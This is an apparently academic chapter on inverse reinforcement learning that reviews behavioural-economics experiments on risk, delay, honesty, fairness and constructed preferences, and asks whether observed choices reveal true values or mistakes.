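A person might misunderstand an odd selling procedure but still know how she feels about an ordinary gamble. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests whether people's prices for gambles show how they feel about risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, such as 10 that each held $25 and 90 that were empty. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid the participant its contents. In the mirror version, as Oprea calls it, the participant got the average of all 100 boxes. Ten boxes of $25 hold $250, so the mirror paid $2.50 for certain.

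The price someone puts on a lottery can reflect a taste for risk, so we can't say that $5 is the wrong price for a 10% chance of $25. A mirror of that lottery has no risk and is worth $2.50, so anyone who prefers it to $4 in cash gives up $1.50 for nothing. Harrison hoped to remove the influence of risk preferences by paying people in lottery tickets, and mirrors do this more simply.

People's prices for lotteries usually differ from the lotteries' average payoffs in a way psychologists call the fourfold pattern. The table gives an example of each part.

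| Contents of the 100 boxes | Average | How people usually price the lottery | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hold $25 | $2.50 | Above the average | They like risk |
| 90 hold $25 | $22.50 | Below the average | They dislike risk |
| 10 take away $25 | −$2.50 | They would pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | They dislike risk |
| 90 take away $25 | −$22.50 | They would pay less than $22.50 to avoid it | They like risk |

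Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains the pattern as people giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The theory also includes loss aversion, which was the explanation given for why owners in the mug experiments ask so much.

Oprea recruited 184 people online for the main version of his experiment. Each priced twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a series of simpler alternatives. The pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, though it should have vanished in the mirrors if it came from tastes for risk. The median difference between a person's prices for a lottery and its mirror was zero in every task.

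Loss aversion also appeared in the mirrors, about 80% as strongly. In one task, half the boxes took away $10 and half paid a larger amount, which rose from one choice to the next. People typically accepted only if the gain was at least one and a half times the loss. In the mirror, a typical participant would therefore turn down boxes with a $14 gain, even though she would have received their average of $2 for certain.

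People who showed the pattern strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classifies 59% of participants as showing it at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, and another 22% as showing it in both but more strongly in lotteries. Only 14% showed it in lotteries alone, which is what we would expect of everyone with the pattern if it came purely from a taste for risk.

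He concludes that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a set of boxes is worth. The difficulty doesn't seem to be mainly arithmetic, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He suggests that many people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly and settle for a rough guess. The guesses depended heavily on how he asked for them. Having another group state prices under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, instead of choosing from lists, changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

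Again, participants had little reason to be careful. In the main version, each had a 20% chance that one of her several hundred choices would count, so someone who priced the $2.50 mirror at $6.50 lost about a fifth of a cent on average. Oprea also ran a version with 113 university students, five times the incentives and more training. The fourfold pattern became substantially weaker for both lotteries and mirrors, and was now 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. For loss aversion, that figure fell to 54%. Higher pay, better training and different participants may each have contributed.

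### Were the participants confused?

If participants thought that the mirrors were lotteries, their prices for mirrors could reflect a real taste for risk, and Oprea's argument would fail. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that the instructions confused many participants. Participants priced either all the lotteries first or all the mirrors first, and before each set they answered questions about how it paid. For example, they had to say how likely they were to receive $16 if half the boxes held $16 and the rest were empty. The correct answer is 50% for the lottery and 0% for the mirror, which always pays $8.

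Three-quarters of participants made at least one mistake on these questions. The participants who made none seemed to understand best, and they priced mirrors and lotteries differently. Their median price for a mirror was its correct value, but their median price for a lottery still followed prospect theory.

Simonsohn, on the research blog Data Colada, adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent prices, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in the earlier experiments he looked at. Even participants who had made no mistakes on the questions gave incoherent prices more often than those in any of the earlier experiments.

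Careless answers on this scale don't cancel out; they pull the average toward the middle. Suppose four people in five price every mirror correctly and the fifth picks a random number between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average price will be $4.50 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.50 for the $22.50 mirror. This looks just like giving too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The median is correct in both cases, because most people got both prices right.

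Even the Boltzmann model predicts the pattern. Suppose people state selling prices under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with drawn prices from $0 to $25, and β is 1.2 per dollar, about the same as for the less burdened students in Athens. The model predicts an average price of about $4.70 for the $2.50 mirror and $20.30 for the $22.50 one. It assumes no taste for risk. People make costlier errors less often, but they have much more room to err above $2.50 than below it. An analyst who didn't account for the limits of the scale would have to explain these prices with a taste for long shots.

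### Oprea's reply

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, says that the effect disappears because of the change from averages to medians. When he keeps only the people who made no mistakes on the questions but uses averages, as in his original analysis, the mirrors still show both the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and both results are highly significant. He also points out that about 75% of the errors went in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

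The 75% figure is not strong evidence for any particular shortcut. Random prices between $0 and $25 would be too high 90% of the time for the $2.50 mirror, and too low 90% of the time for the $22.50 one. Oprea would not see this as a problem, because he counts random and half-hearted answers among the shortcuts he set out to measure. Simonsohn calls such answers measurement error. Oprea wonders whether much of the disagreement is about words.

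His defence against the charge of confusion is more convincing. The questions were meant to teach the rules, so participants had to correct each mistake before going on and lost nothing by guessing. Their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Only 10% consistently answered as if they had confused a mirror with a lottery. Participants who made more mistakes showed a stronger pattern in lotteries as well as in mirrors. Low effort would explain why their lottery prices were worse, but mistaking mirrors for lotteries would not.

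The correlation between each person's lottery prices and mirror prices also remained when Oprea removed everyone who made a mistake on the questions. His argument about lotteries depends on this correlation more than on the 97%. But Simonsohn's explanation also accounts for the correlation, because people who answer carelessly in one version will probably answer carelessly in the other.

A more important disagreement is whether people were equally careless in the older experiments that made prospect theory famous. If incoherent prices really were about seven times as common in Oprea's experiment as in those older ones, his experiment may exaggerate how much of the older evidence comes from carelessness. Oprea has not accepted this comparison and says it rests on a small selection of studies.

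Simonsohn prefers to ask people for a simple choice, for instance between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers push the result towards an even split, so they can't create the fourfold pattern. Two follow-up experiments that used such choices got different results. Ferdinand Vieider found that people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries, and Oprea says that few of Vieider's participants were incoherent. George Wu, who co-wrote the comment, found large differences. The probabilities made no difference with mirrors, but with lotteries people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, as prospect theory predicts. Even so, only about half of them took the 10% chance.

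Wu's result shows that people can handle mirrors well and still follow the pattern with lotteries. It doesn't prove that the pattern is a taste, because to value a lottery, a person must not only find the average but also work out how she feels about the risk, which may be harder. In a 2019 experiment that Oprea describes, Martínez-Marquina and colleagues found that people often bid too much for objects of uncertain value. When the researchers removed the uncertainty, the rate of overbidding fell by 20 percentage points, but not to zero. The 20 points could be mistakes that risk makes more likely, so an analyst can't assume that what remains after subtracting the mirror errors is a taste for risk.

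### Payments that only look delayed

The prices people put on delayed money are a similar puzzle for economists. They usually fall steeply over the first month of delay and much less for each month after that, whereas a constant discount rate would lower them by the same percentage every month. Economists call the observed pattern hyperbolic discounting and often interpret it as present bias, an extra pull towards anything immediate.

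Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, apply the mirror idea to delay. They ask people to value a payment that shrinks in steps, as a discounted payment would, but they pay what is left immediately, so patience is irrelevant. People's valuations showed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as with real delays. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problem more complicated.

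For example, suppose $25 shrinks by 4% at each step, so that it is worth $24 after one step and $15.32 after twelve. In the same imaginary group as before, four people in five are right and the fifth picks a random price up to $25, so the average price will be $21.70 after one step and $14.76 after twelve. An analyst who thinks each step is a month's delay will see a loss of 13% for the first month. If he models present bias as a fixed penalty on anything that isn't immediate, he will estimate a penalty of 10% and a monthly discount of 3.4%, when the correct figures are zero and 4%.

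Random answers can produce this pattern, but Enke and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that people don't adjust their answers enough for longer delays when a problem is hard. In an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they report that ignoring these mistakes "severely inflates" estimates of present bias. They also found that people's errors with the undelayed payments strongly predicted their choices about real delays. These results concern sums of money, so they leave open how much real impatience is involved when someone puts off writing a thesis or lights a cigarette.

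### A taste in the reward function, or a mistake in the planner?

An IRL researcher can fit people's choices about risk or delay better by adding a taste to the reward function, such as a liking for long shots or for immediate payment. But if people chose as they did because they had trouble working out what the options were worth, the researcher has mistaken that difficulty for a preference.

Whether a price reflects a preference or a mistake matters when a machine acts on it. Suppose a woman prices a 10% chance of $25 at $5, and an assistant concludes that she likes long shots. It should then buy such tickets for her at $4.50 whenever it can, at an average loss of $2 each. If her price was a rough guess at a hard problem, the assistant shouldn't buy them, because it can do the calculation she wanted to avoid. If she had given the same price for a mirror, buying it for her at $4.50 would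 be plainly wrong, because it would pay $2.50 every time.

An apparent taste that comes from rough guessing should also change when the question is asked differently. In Oprea's experiment, people's answers depended far more on whether the question used lists or stated prices than on whether risk was present. A reward function learned from one form of question would therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same people and the same boxes. A researcher could check for this by asking for the same values in two ways and comparing the tastes the model infers from each.

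Peter Wakker, an economist who works on prospect theory, thinks Oprea draws the wrong conclusion. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he accepts that people can show the same pattern without risk, but says this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to. They expected similar patterns outside gambling and did not claim that the patterns were rational. Risk preferences may have a lot in common with riskless ones and still be risk preferences, and Wakker compares Oprea's inference to denying that we are human because we share most of our genes with other apes.

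Part of this dispute comes from the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever people choose, mistakes included, while Oprea uses it only for what would be better for them. The usual meaning is good enough for a forward test, because if people overpay for small chances, a model that includes this will predict their choices better, whatever the cause. The difference matters for IRL, because an assistant has to know which choices to imitate and which to correct.

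Wakker agrees that some of the pattern needs correcting. In 2001, he and two colleagues proposed estimating how much people overweight and underweight probabilities, removing this from their choices, and treating what is left as their true tastes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this moves probability weighting from the reward function to the planner. But researchers must first decide that the weighting is a mistake, and they can't infer that from people's choices.

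Oprea's mirrors don't settle whether overpricing a lottery is a mistake or a taste for risk either. A woman might overprice a mirror because she didn't bother to work out the average, and overprice a lottery because she enjoys hoping for $25. She might price both at $5, but only the mirror's price would be a mistake. Oprea claims only that people's prices for lotteries are an unreliable way to find their tastes for risk, not that those tastes don't exist.

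One possible way to separate the two cases is to ask people how sure they are that they chose what was best for them. In Oprea's experiment, people who doubted their answers showed the pattern more strongly. According to *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim and colleagues tested in 2026 whether such doubts are a reliable sign of a mistake. The question about certainty is easy to misread. Someone considering a gamble might think it is about how sure she is of winning, so the note includes a comprehension question about what the researchers mean by certainty.

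## When people turn down the money

A participant who asks $3 for a card worth $2 presumably wanted more money and made a mistake. Other participants can see how to earn more and choose not to. For them, the payment scheme is only part of the reward function, and a researcher who treats it as the whole will mistake something they value for an error. The bidders who seemed to enjoy winning may have knowingly given up money for it, but auctions are difficult enough that they may have bid too high by mistake, so a task that nobody could get wrong gives clearer evidence.

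### A die that only the participant can see

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) designed a task in which each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. Higher reports earn more money, for instance $1 per spot. Nobody can check the roll, so a person who cares only about money should report a six whatever she rolled. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but he can check whether the group reported each number about a sixth of the time, as expected from honest reports.

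Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Some of the studies used coins or draws from an urn instead of dice. On a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is the most that liars could earn, the average was 0.234. People therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment is $1 and the bottom one is nothing, an honest group would average 50 cents each, and these participants would have averaged 62 cents.

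Larger payments barely changed how much people lied, although the most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Practice didn't make people greedier either. Abeler and colleagues find that in experiments where people reported many coin flips, fewer than one in 20 claimed the winning side every time. They also cite several studies in which behaviour in the task correlated with cheating outside the laboratory, so honesty seems to be a value that people bring to the experiment.

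### What a money-only model makes of honesty

Suppose a lie would pay someone $5 more than the truth, and she tells the truth three times in four. If an analyst assumes that money is her only reward, the Boltzmann model gives

P(lie)/P(truth) = exp(β × 5) = 1/3

so β is ln(1/3)/5, or about −0.22 per dollar. A negative β means that she prefers less money. The analyst knows precisely what he paid her, and he has still ended up with the money-hater from Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle. If he carries this β over to another task, where she picks A over B 73% of the time, he will conclude that B is worth about $4.50 more to her than A.

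He could instead suppose that telling the truth is worth h dollars to her, so that β × (5 − h) = ln(1/3). If β is 0.5 per dollar, h is $7.20, and if β is 2, h is $5.55. To find out which pair of values is right, he can change the payment. If a lie paid $10, she would lie 80% of the time under the first pair and nearly always under the second. But since larger payments hardly changed people's reports in the pooled studies, one fixed price for honesty probably doesn't describe most people. Either the price rises with the amount at stake, or few people have a price within the range that researchers have tried.

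A positive β can be misleading too. If people ignored the die and chose a report by the Boltzmann formula, with $1 per spot and a β of 0.2, their average report would be 4.07, close to the 4.09 or so implied by the pooled result. The formula predicts that 26% would report a six and 10% a one, compared with 27% and 7% in a model that Abeler and colleagues fitted to the pooled die rolls, which includes honesty. They also prove that a model with random errors and concern only for money can produce all the main patterns in the pooled data. That model would have passed a forward test on those reports, even though its explanation of them would have been completely wrong.

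### Why people tell the truth

Random error was one of eleven explanations that fitted the pooled data. In others, people dislike lying, worry about their reputation, or compare themselves with everyone else. To choose between the explanations, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford.

In the first experiment, students drew a chip marked 4 or 10 and reported its number to claim that many pounds. When 5 of the 50 chips were 10s, 45% of students claimed a 10. When 30 were 10s, 87% claimed one. If nobody who drew a 10 claimed a 4, about 39% of those who drew a 4 lied in the first group and 67% in the second. Students who ignored their chips and answered at random would have claimed 10s equally often in both groups. Students who only disliked lying would have lied equally often after drawing a 4, because the lie and the gain were the same in both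 groups. But a false claim is more believable when real 10s are common, which matters to someone who wants to seem honest.

The second experiment changed what students believed about other people. One group guessed on average that 41% of earlier participants had claimed a 10, and the other guessed 62%. The two groups then claimed 10s 55% and 49% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people lie because they think others do, although the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points.

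In the third, some students drew their number on a computer that recorded it, then took their pay from an envelope of coins. The experimenters could compare the coins with the draw but could not tell who had sat at which desk. These students claimed significantly less than students whose draws left no record. None of them claimed less than they had drawn, though people making random errors sometimes would. About 40% of those who lied claimed less than the maximum.

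Only two of the eleven explanations survived, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In one, people care how likely it is that others think they lied. In the other, they care what their report suggests about how much they mind lying. A twelfth explanation that nobody has written down might also fit, as Abeler and colleagues acknowledge. Their simple version of the first is

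utility = payment − 3 (if she lied) − θ × (share of liars among people giving the same report)

where θ, the weight she puts on her reputation, is anywhere from 0 to 12. With payments of $1 to $6, the model predicts that 37% of reported sixes and 15% of reported fives will be lies, and no lower reports will be. For a person who rolled a one, the utilities are as follows.

| Weight on reputation (θ) | Reports one | Reports five | Reports six |
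|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.65 | −0.33 |

The person in the middle row reports a five because a six would look too suspicious. This fits the pooled studies, where people reported the second-highest number more often than they would by chance in almost every die experiment. But it makes her reward function harder to infer, because the value she places on reporting a six depends on how many other people are lying about theirs. An estimate of that value that is correct in one experiment could be wrong in the next, even if the payments are the same.

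### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any offer above zero. But according to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, responders reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time. Proposers seem to expect this. In the 37 papers reviewed in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004), they offered 40% on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers.

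Suppose a responder accepts $5 out of $10 95% of the time, but accepts $2 only half the time. In a money-only model, her β is 0.59 per dollar based on the first offer and zero based on the second, which would mean that money has no effect on her choices. Adding a $2 penalty for an unfair split would let the model fit both offers with a β of 0.59.

This repair fails because the penalty depends on more than the split. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders rejected an offer of 2 out of 10 more often when the proposer could have chosen an even split than when the only alternative was to keep everything. Who makes the offer also matters. In *Money talks*, responders rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from a computer.

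Larger stakes did not make people less honest in the die task, but they can make people less likely to reject unfair offers. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) used much larger stakes than earlier researchers and found that rejections of unfair offers approached zero. Smith's dominance condition can therefore be met in this game if the stakes are high enough. Larger rewards might also meet it in the die task, since nobody in the pooled studies could gain more than $50 by lying.

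### Payments that reduce effort

Both cases allow for a trade-off between money and something else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that a payment can also change the thing people weigh it against.

"Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes two experiments. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 shekels to take a 50-question reasoning test. Some got nothing more, and the others also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. In the second, pairs of teenagers collected for charity door to door, either unpaid or for a commission of 1% or 10%.

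| Task | No extra pay | Smallest pay | Higher pay | Highest pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Charity: average shekels collected | 239 | 154 | 219 | not tried |

In both experiments, people did worst when they were offered the smallest payment. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people who are offered money start to think of the task as a job, and 0.1 shekels per answer is a poor wage.

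The evidence for this drop is not very strong. In each experiment it was significant only at the 10% level. Much of the drop on the test came from students who barely tried, since 11 students with the smallest payment and 6 with no extra pay got fewer than 16 answers right. Without them, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If the effect is real, it undermines an assumption behind dominance. In Harrison's inequality, c, the subjective cost of an action, stays fixed as the experimenter raises the pay. But if a student enjoys puzzles until someone offers her a very small payment for them, the offer has raised c. An analyst who compared only the unpaid and lowest-paid groups would conclude that students dislike money, while one who compared only the lowest-paid group with the group earning 1 shekel would conclude that they respond to it strongly.

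A researcher may not expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for every answer a test-taker got right, and let them offer the test-taker 0.1 shekels of it as an incentive. Forty-six made the offer. Based on the averages above, they would earn about 21 shekels each, compared with 28 if they offered nothing.

### Keeping other motives out

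Experimenters can offer more money, but Ariely and Gneezy report experiments in the United States and rural India in which very high rewards often made people perform worse. Experimenters can also keep choices private, so that participants don't have to worry about how they look. They can use neutral wording, such as asking people to trade "units" instead of medicine. They can also pick tasks with no moral content, where nobody can lie or be treated unfairly. Replacing a human proposer with a computer comes close to this, and it roughly halved the rejections in *Money talks*.

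These measures make the reward better known by removing things that affect people's choices outside the experiment. Suppose a researcher fits a model to a woman's responses to a computer's offers, then uses it to interpret her refusal of a $2,000 raise after a colleague got $8,000. Because the model leaves out fairness, he will have to conclude that she dislikes the job or made an arithmetic mistake. The model may accurately describe how she pursues money when nothing else matters to her, but she seldom makes important decisions under those conditions.

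Researchers who study lying face the same choice. In one popular alternative to the die, people solve maths problems, mark their own work, destroy the answer sheet and report a score. Abeler and colleagues consider this less abstract, but the experimenter no longer knows what honest reports would look like, which makes theories harder to test. The die task provides that knowledge by leaving out most of what complicates real dishonesty. Unlike a shopkeeper filling in a tax return, a participant has to report a single number, so she can't be vague or leave something out, and she can hardly persuade herself that a two was really a six.

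People also claimed less when the experimenters could check their draws, even anonymously. Abeler and colleagues warn that evidence gathered this way would be misleading about situations where nobody can check. People who demonstrate a task for IRL usually know someone is recording them, so they may do some things for the observer's benefit.

Still, researchers know about all these departures only because they knew the payments. In the die task, they could calculate what honest people and pure money-maximisers would earn, and see that participants fell in between. The result is hard to dismiss as a mistake, since everyone can see that a six pays more than a two. The experimenters could also change the payments and the odds, which let them rule out nine of the eleven explanations. An analyst who sees only the shopkeeper's tax return can't tell whether she turned down any money. She may have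 reported her income honestly because she values honesty or because she was afraid of an audit, or she may have hidden half of it.

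## From assigned rewards to people's own values

The table compares the main experiments. In each, researchers knew at least part of the reward, so they could see where a rationality model went wrong.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Test | Which model did best | Own values observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston sealed-bid auctions | Assigned values, with profits paid | Inverse | Risk-averse bidding, with a coefficient from earlier experiments | No |
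| Advertising auctions | Assigned value per click, paid | Inverse | Quantal regret | No |
| Delivery game | Lessons and a flat fee | Both | Segment regret | No |
| Lunar Lander | Rules of the game | Forward | Sensible choices based on false beliefs about the controls | No |
| Overcooked | Rules of the game | Forward | Habits that persist | No |
| Tokens and mugs | Redemption values, then real goods | Forward | For tokens, trading whenever it pays; for mugs, disputed | Yes |
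| Boxes of money | Certain payments and lotteries | Forward | Disputed | Partly (taste for risk) |
| Private die rolls | Payment for each report | Forward | A wish to be honest and to look honest | Yes (honesty) |

Researchers seldom tested the best-performing model from one experiment in another. Only the mug experiment gave the same people nearly the same task with assigned values and with their own. The model that worked for tokens, which had assigned values, failed for mugs, which people valued for themselves.

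### The argument for trusting a model

Suppose that a model does pass one of these tests. Someone who wants to use it on people's own values has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The reward that the experimenter assigned was the one participants acted on.
2. The model recovered that reward from their behaviour.
3. People turn their own values into behaviour by the same process.

Therefore, the model recovers people's own values from their behaviour.

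Experimenters can check much of this. If bidders enjoy winning or participants care about honesty, the assigned reward is only part of the real one, but changing the payments can reveal that. Experimenters can also check whether the model recovered the reward by comparing its estimates with the assigned values. Premise 3, the assumption of carry-over, is much harder to check because researchers have no true values to compare the estimates with.

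A model's parameters have to carry over as well as its formula. Suppose a woman has seen several flats for only twenty minutes each, and chooses between them less reliably than she chooses between payments. An analyst who estimates β from her choices between payments and uses it to interpret her choices between flats will underestimate how much the flats differ in value to her, even though he has the right formula.

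### Do people have values to recover?

A token's value is a number on a form, and it stays the same while the owner decides what to do. Many psychologists doubt that people's own values are like this. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of experiments suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

In one of these experiments, people at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Among the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

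An analyst would conclude from these people's choices alone that they valued the safer bet more, and from their prices alone that they valued it less. Slovic attributes this to how people set prices: they start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that used special incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted.

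The casino bets paid money, so this problem is not limited to people's own values. But people often have even less to guide them when they rely on their own values. In another problem that Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. A reward function learned from the choices would therefore put a much higher price on a life than one learned from the filled-in numbers.

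An arbitrary number can change how much people will pay for ordinary products. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real sales. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

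However, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people's first answer is partly arbitrary and that they keep their later answers consistent with it. For example, someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will offer more for a rare one.

This pattern is a problem for IRL because it looks like good data. An analyst who fitted the Boltzmann model to one student's later choices could find them very orderly, and so get a high β and a precise estimate of what the keyboard was worth to her. He couldn't tell from those choices that the estimate depended on her social security number. He could probably still rank similar products correctly, but an assistant deciding whether to buy her a keyboard for $30 would also need to know how much it was worth to her.

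### Values that conflict or change

The road-safety problem is hard partly because it sets lives against money. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who argues that people have many goals they cannot measure on a common scale, so there may be nothing for them to maximise. Kahneman expressed a similar view in emails published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024). He had noticed that some people gave conflicting answers to two versions of a problem about saving lives. When he pointed out the conflict, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them more genuine than the other, so in such cases a model has no right answer to recover.

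Other values change over time. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) discuss three situations in which what people do appears to change what motivates them: discovering a preference, acquiring a taste and forming a habit. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) point out in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* that firms and digital platforms often design the experiences through which consumers find out what they like. An analyst who fits one fixed reward function to five years of someone's behaviour may get an average of several rewards that the person never held at the same time.

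The evidence on how much preferences change is mixed. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, cite two studies that found preferences were somewhat stable over longer periods and changed predictably with people's circumstances. They also cite a study from developing countries whose researchers found very little stability over several years but blamed the experimental measures. An hour-long paid session can't settle the question, because the experimenter keeps the reward fixed.

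### Three defences of carry-over

Smith answered doubts about laboratory evidence with a principle he called parallelism. Under this principle, laboratory findings also apply outside the laboratory, as long as other conditions are similar. He compared this with astronomy, which depends on the assumption that physical laws tested in small experiments on Earth also govern the stars.

Smith has two replies to people who call an experiment unrealistic because it leaves something out. If the theory being tested also leaves it out, the complaint is as much about the theory as about the experiment. If no field data suggest that the missing element matters, the complaint is speculation.

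The Boltzmann model has no term for where a value came from. By Smith's reasoning, a critic who thinks the source matters should object to the model as well as to the tokens. This is fair, but the model is still open to that objection, because the mug markets are evidence that the source does matter, at least for untrained traders. Smith says that theorists should then build the difference between assigned values and people's own values into the theory.

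Demanding field data is less reasonable here because researchers can't check an inferred value the way astronomers can check a predicted position through a telescope. The lack of data against carry-over is therefore only weak evidence for it. Smith himself accepts that a regularity may fail in a richer environment and that only observation can settle the question.

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, offered a different defence, the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Sugden, Plott thinks people have stable and coherent preferences but need practice to act on them. All sorts of biases affect their choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentives and experience, their choices come to reflect what they really want.

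Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that two later experiments eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which Allais-type violations became less common when people repeated their choices with feedback, but not when they repeated them without it.

But penalties for inconsistency would make people consistent whether or not they had discovered what they value. An experimenter can check whether practice moves people towards the value he assigned to a token, but when people use their own values, he can see only that they have settled down. Ariely and colleagues found that people can settle on a value that started from an arbitrary number. Sugden and his co-authors tested Plott's hypothesis directly and found that violations of expected utility often persisted after repeated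 practice with real incentives.

Kahneman objected that Plott's argument uses psychology to explain only people's mistakes. He compared this to a theory of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge how far away things are, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. The objection matters in practice for IRL, because an analyst who assumes that people choose well except when a bias interferes still needs to know which choices are good.

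Even if Plott is right, his hypothesis supports carry-over only for decisions that people have practised. Most people buy groceries every week, but they choose a career or a cancer treatment only a few times in their lives.

The philosopher Francesco Guala is more cautious in *The Methodology of Experimental Economics* (2005), arguing that researchers have to justify each extrapolation from the laboratory separately, with evidence that the experiment and the outside situation are alike in the ways that matter. A commuter comparing the stated times and tolls of two familiar routes is doing something quite like choosing between two payments, so a model from a paid task might well apply. A homeowner setting an asking price for the house where her children grew up has to decide what it is worth to her, understand how the sale works and perhaps overcome some reluctance to sell. A model's success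 in experiments with tokens is little evidence about how she will do any of these things.

### Experiments that come closer to own values

Experimenters can narrow the gap by hiding the assigned value from participants. Nisan and Noti hid it from half of their advertising bidders. Under the next-bid rule, hiding the value increased the bidders' regret and made their values harder to infer.

Delaney and colleagues recruited 646 people online to spend a small budget over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and nine imaginary fruits. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit was worth between 50 and 80 points, but participants began with only a rough guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Participants learned a fruit's true value after buying one unit. Points converted to money.

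Participants learned most of the values but not all of them. Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points and a participant's starting guess is 55. She may keep buying bread, which is worth 65, and never find out that the fruit is better. An analyst who assumes that she knows her own values will infer that the fruit is worth less than 65. Her choices will also become more stable over time, which he could easily mistake for a sign that she knows what she likes. Such mistakes tend to make untried goods look worse than they are, because people who overestimate a fruit usually buy it and learn its true value, while those who underestimate it don't.

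This experiment shows how a model can fail when people don't know their own values, but tasting is much easier in it than in real life, because the software replaces the guess with a correct number after one purchase. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), a person also has true preferences to find, and her choices eventually settle down, but not necessarily on what she would like best.

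Researchers can also combine a known payment with something people care about for themselves. Ariely and colleagues used real money and people's own dislike of an unpleasant noise. They played the noise for 30 seconds to 132 people, most of them students, and had some consider whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then asked participants how much they would have to be paid to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for an average of about 40 cents, and the 50-cent group for about 60.

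The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should have disliked the noise about equally. An analyst who takes the prices at face value must therefore be wrong about at least one group by at least about 10 cents. The error could be much larger, since nobody knows what the noise was really worth to anyone. Participants had just heard the noise, so they weren't guessing what it would be like. The computer also checked each price by asking whether they would accept five cents less or five cents more, which makes it less likely that they simply misunderstood the procedure.

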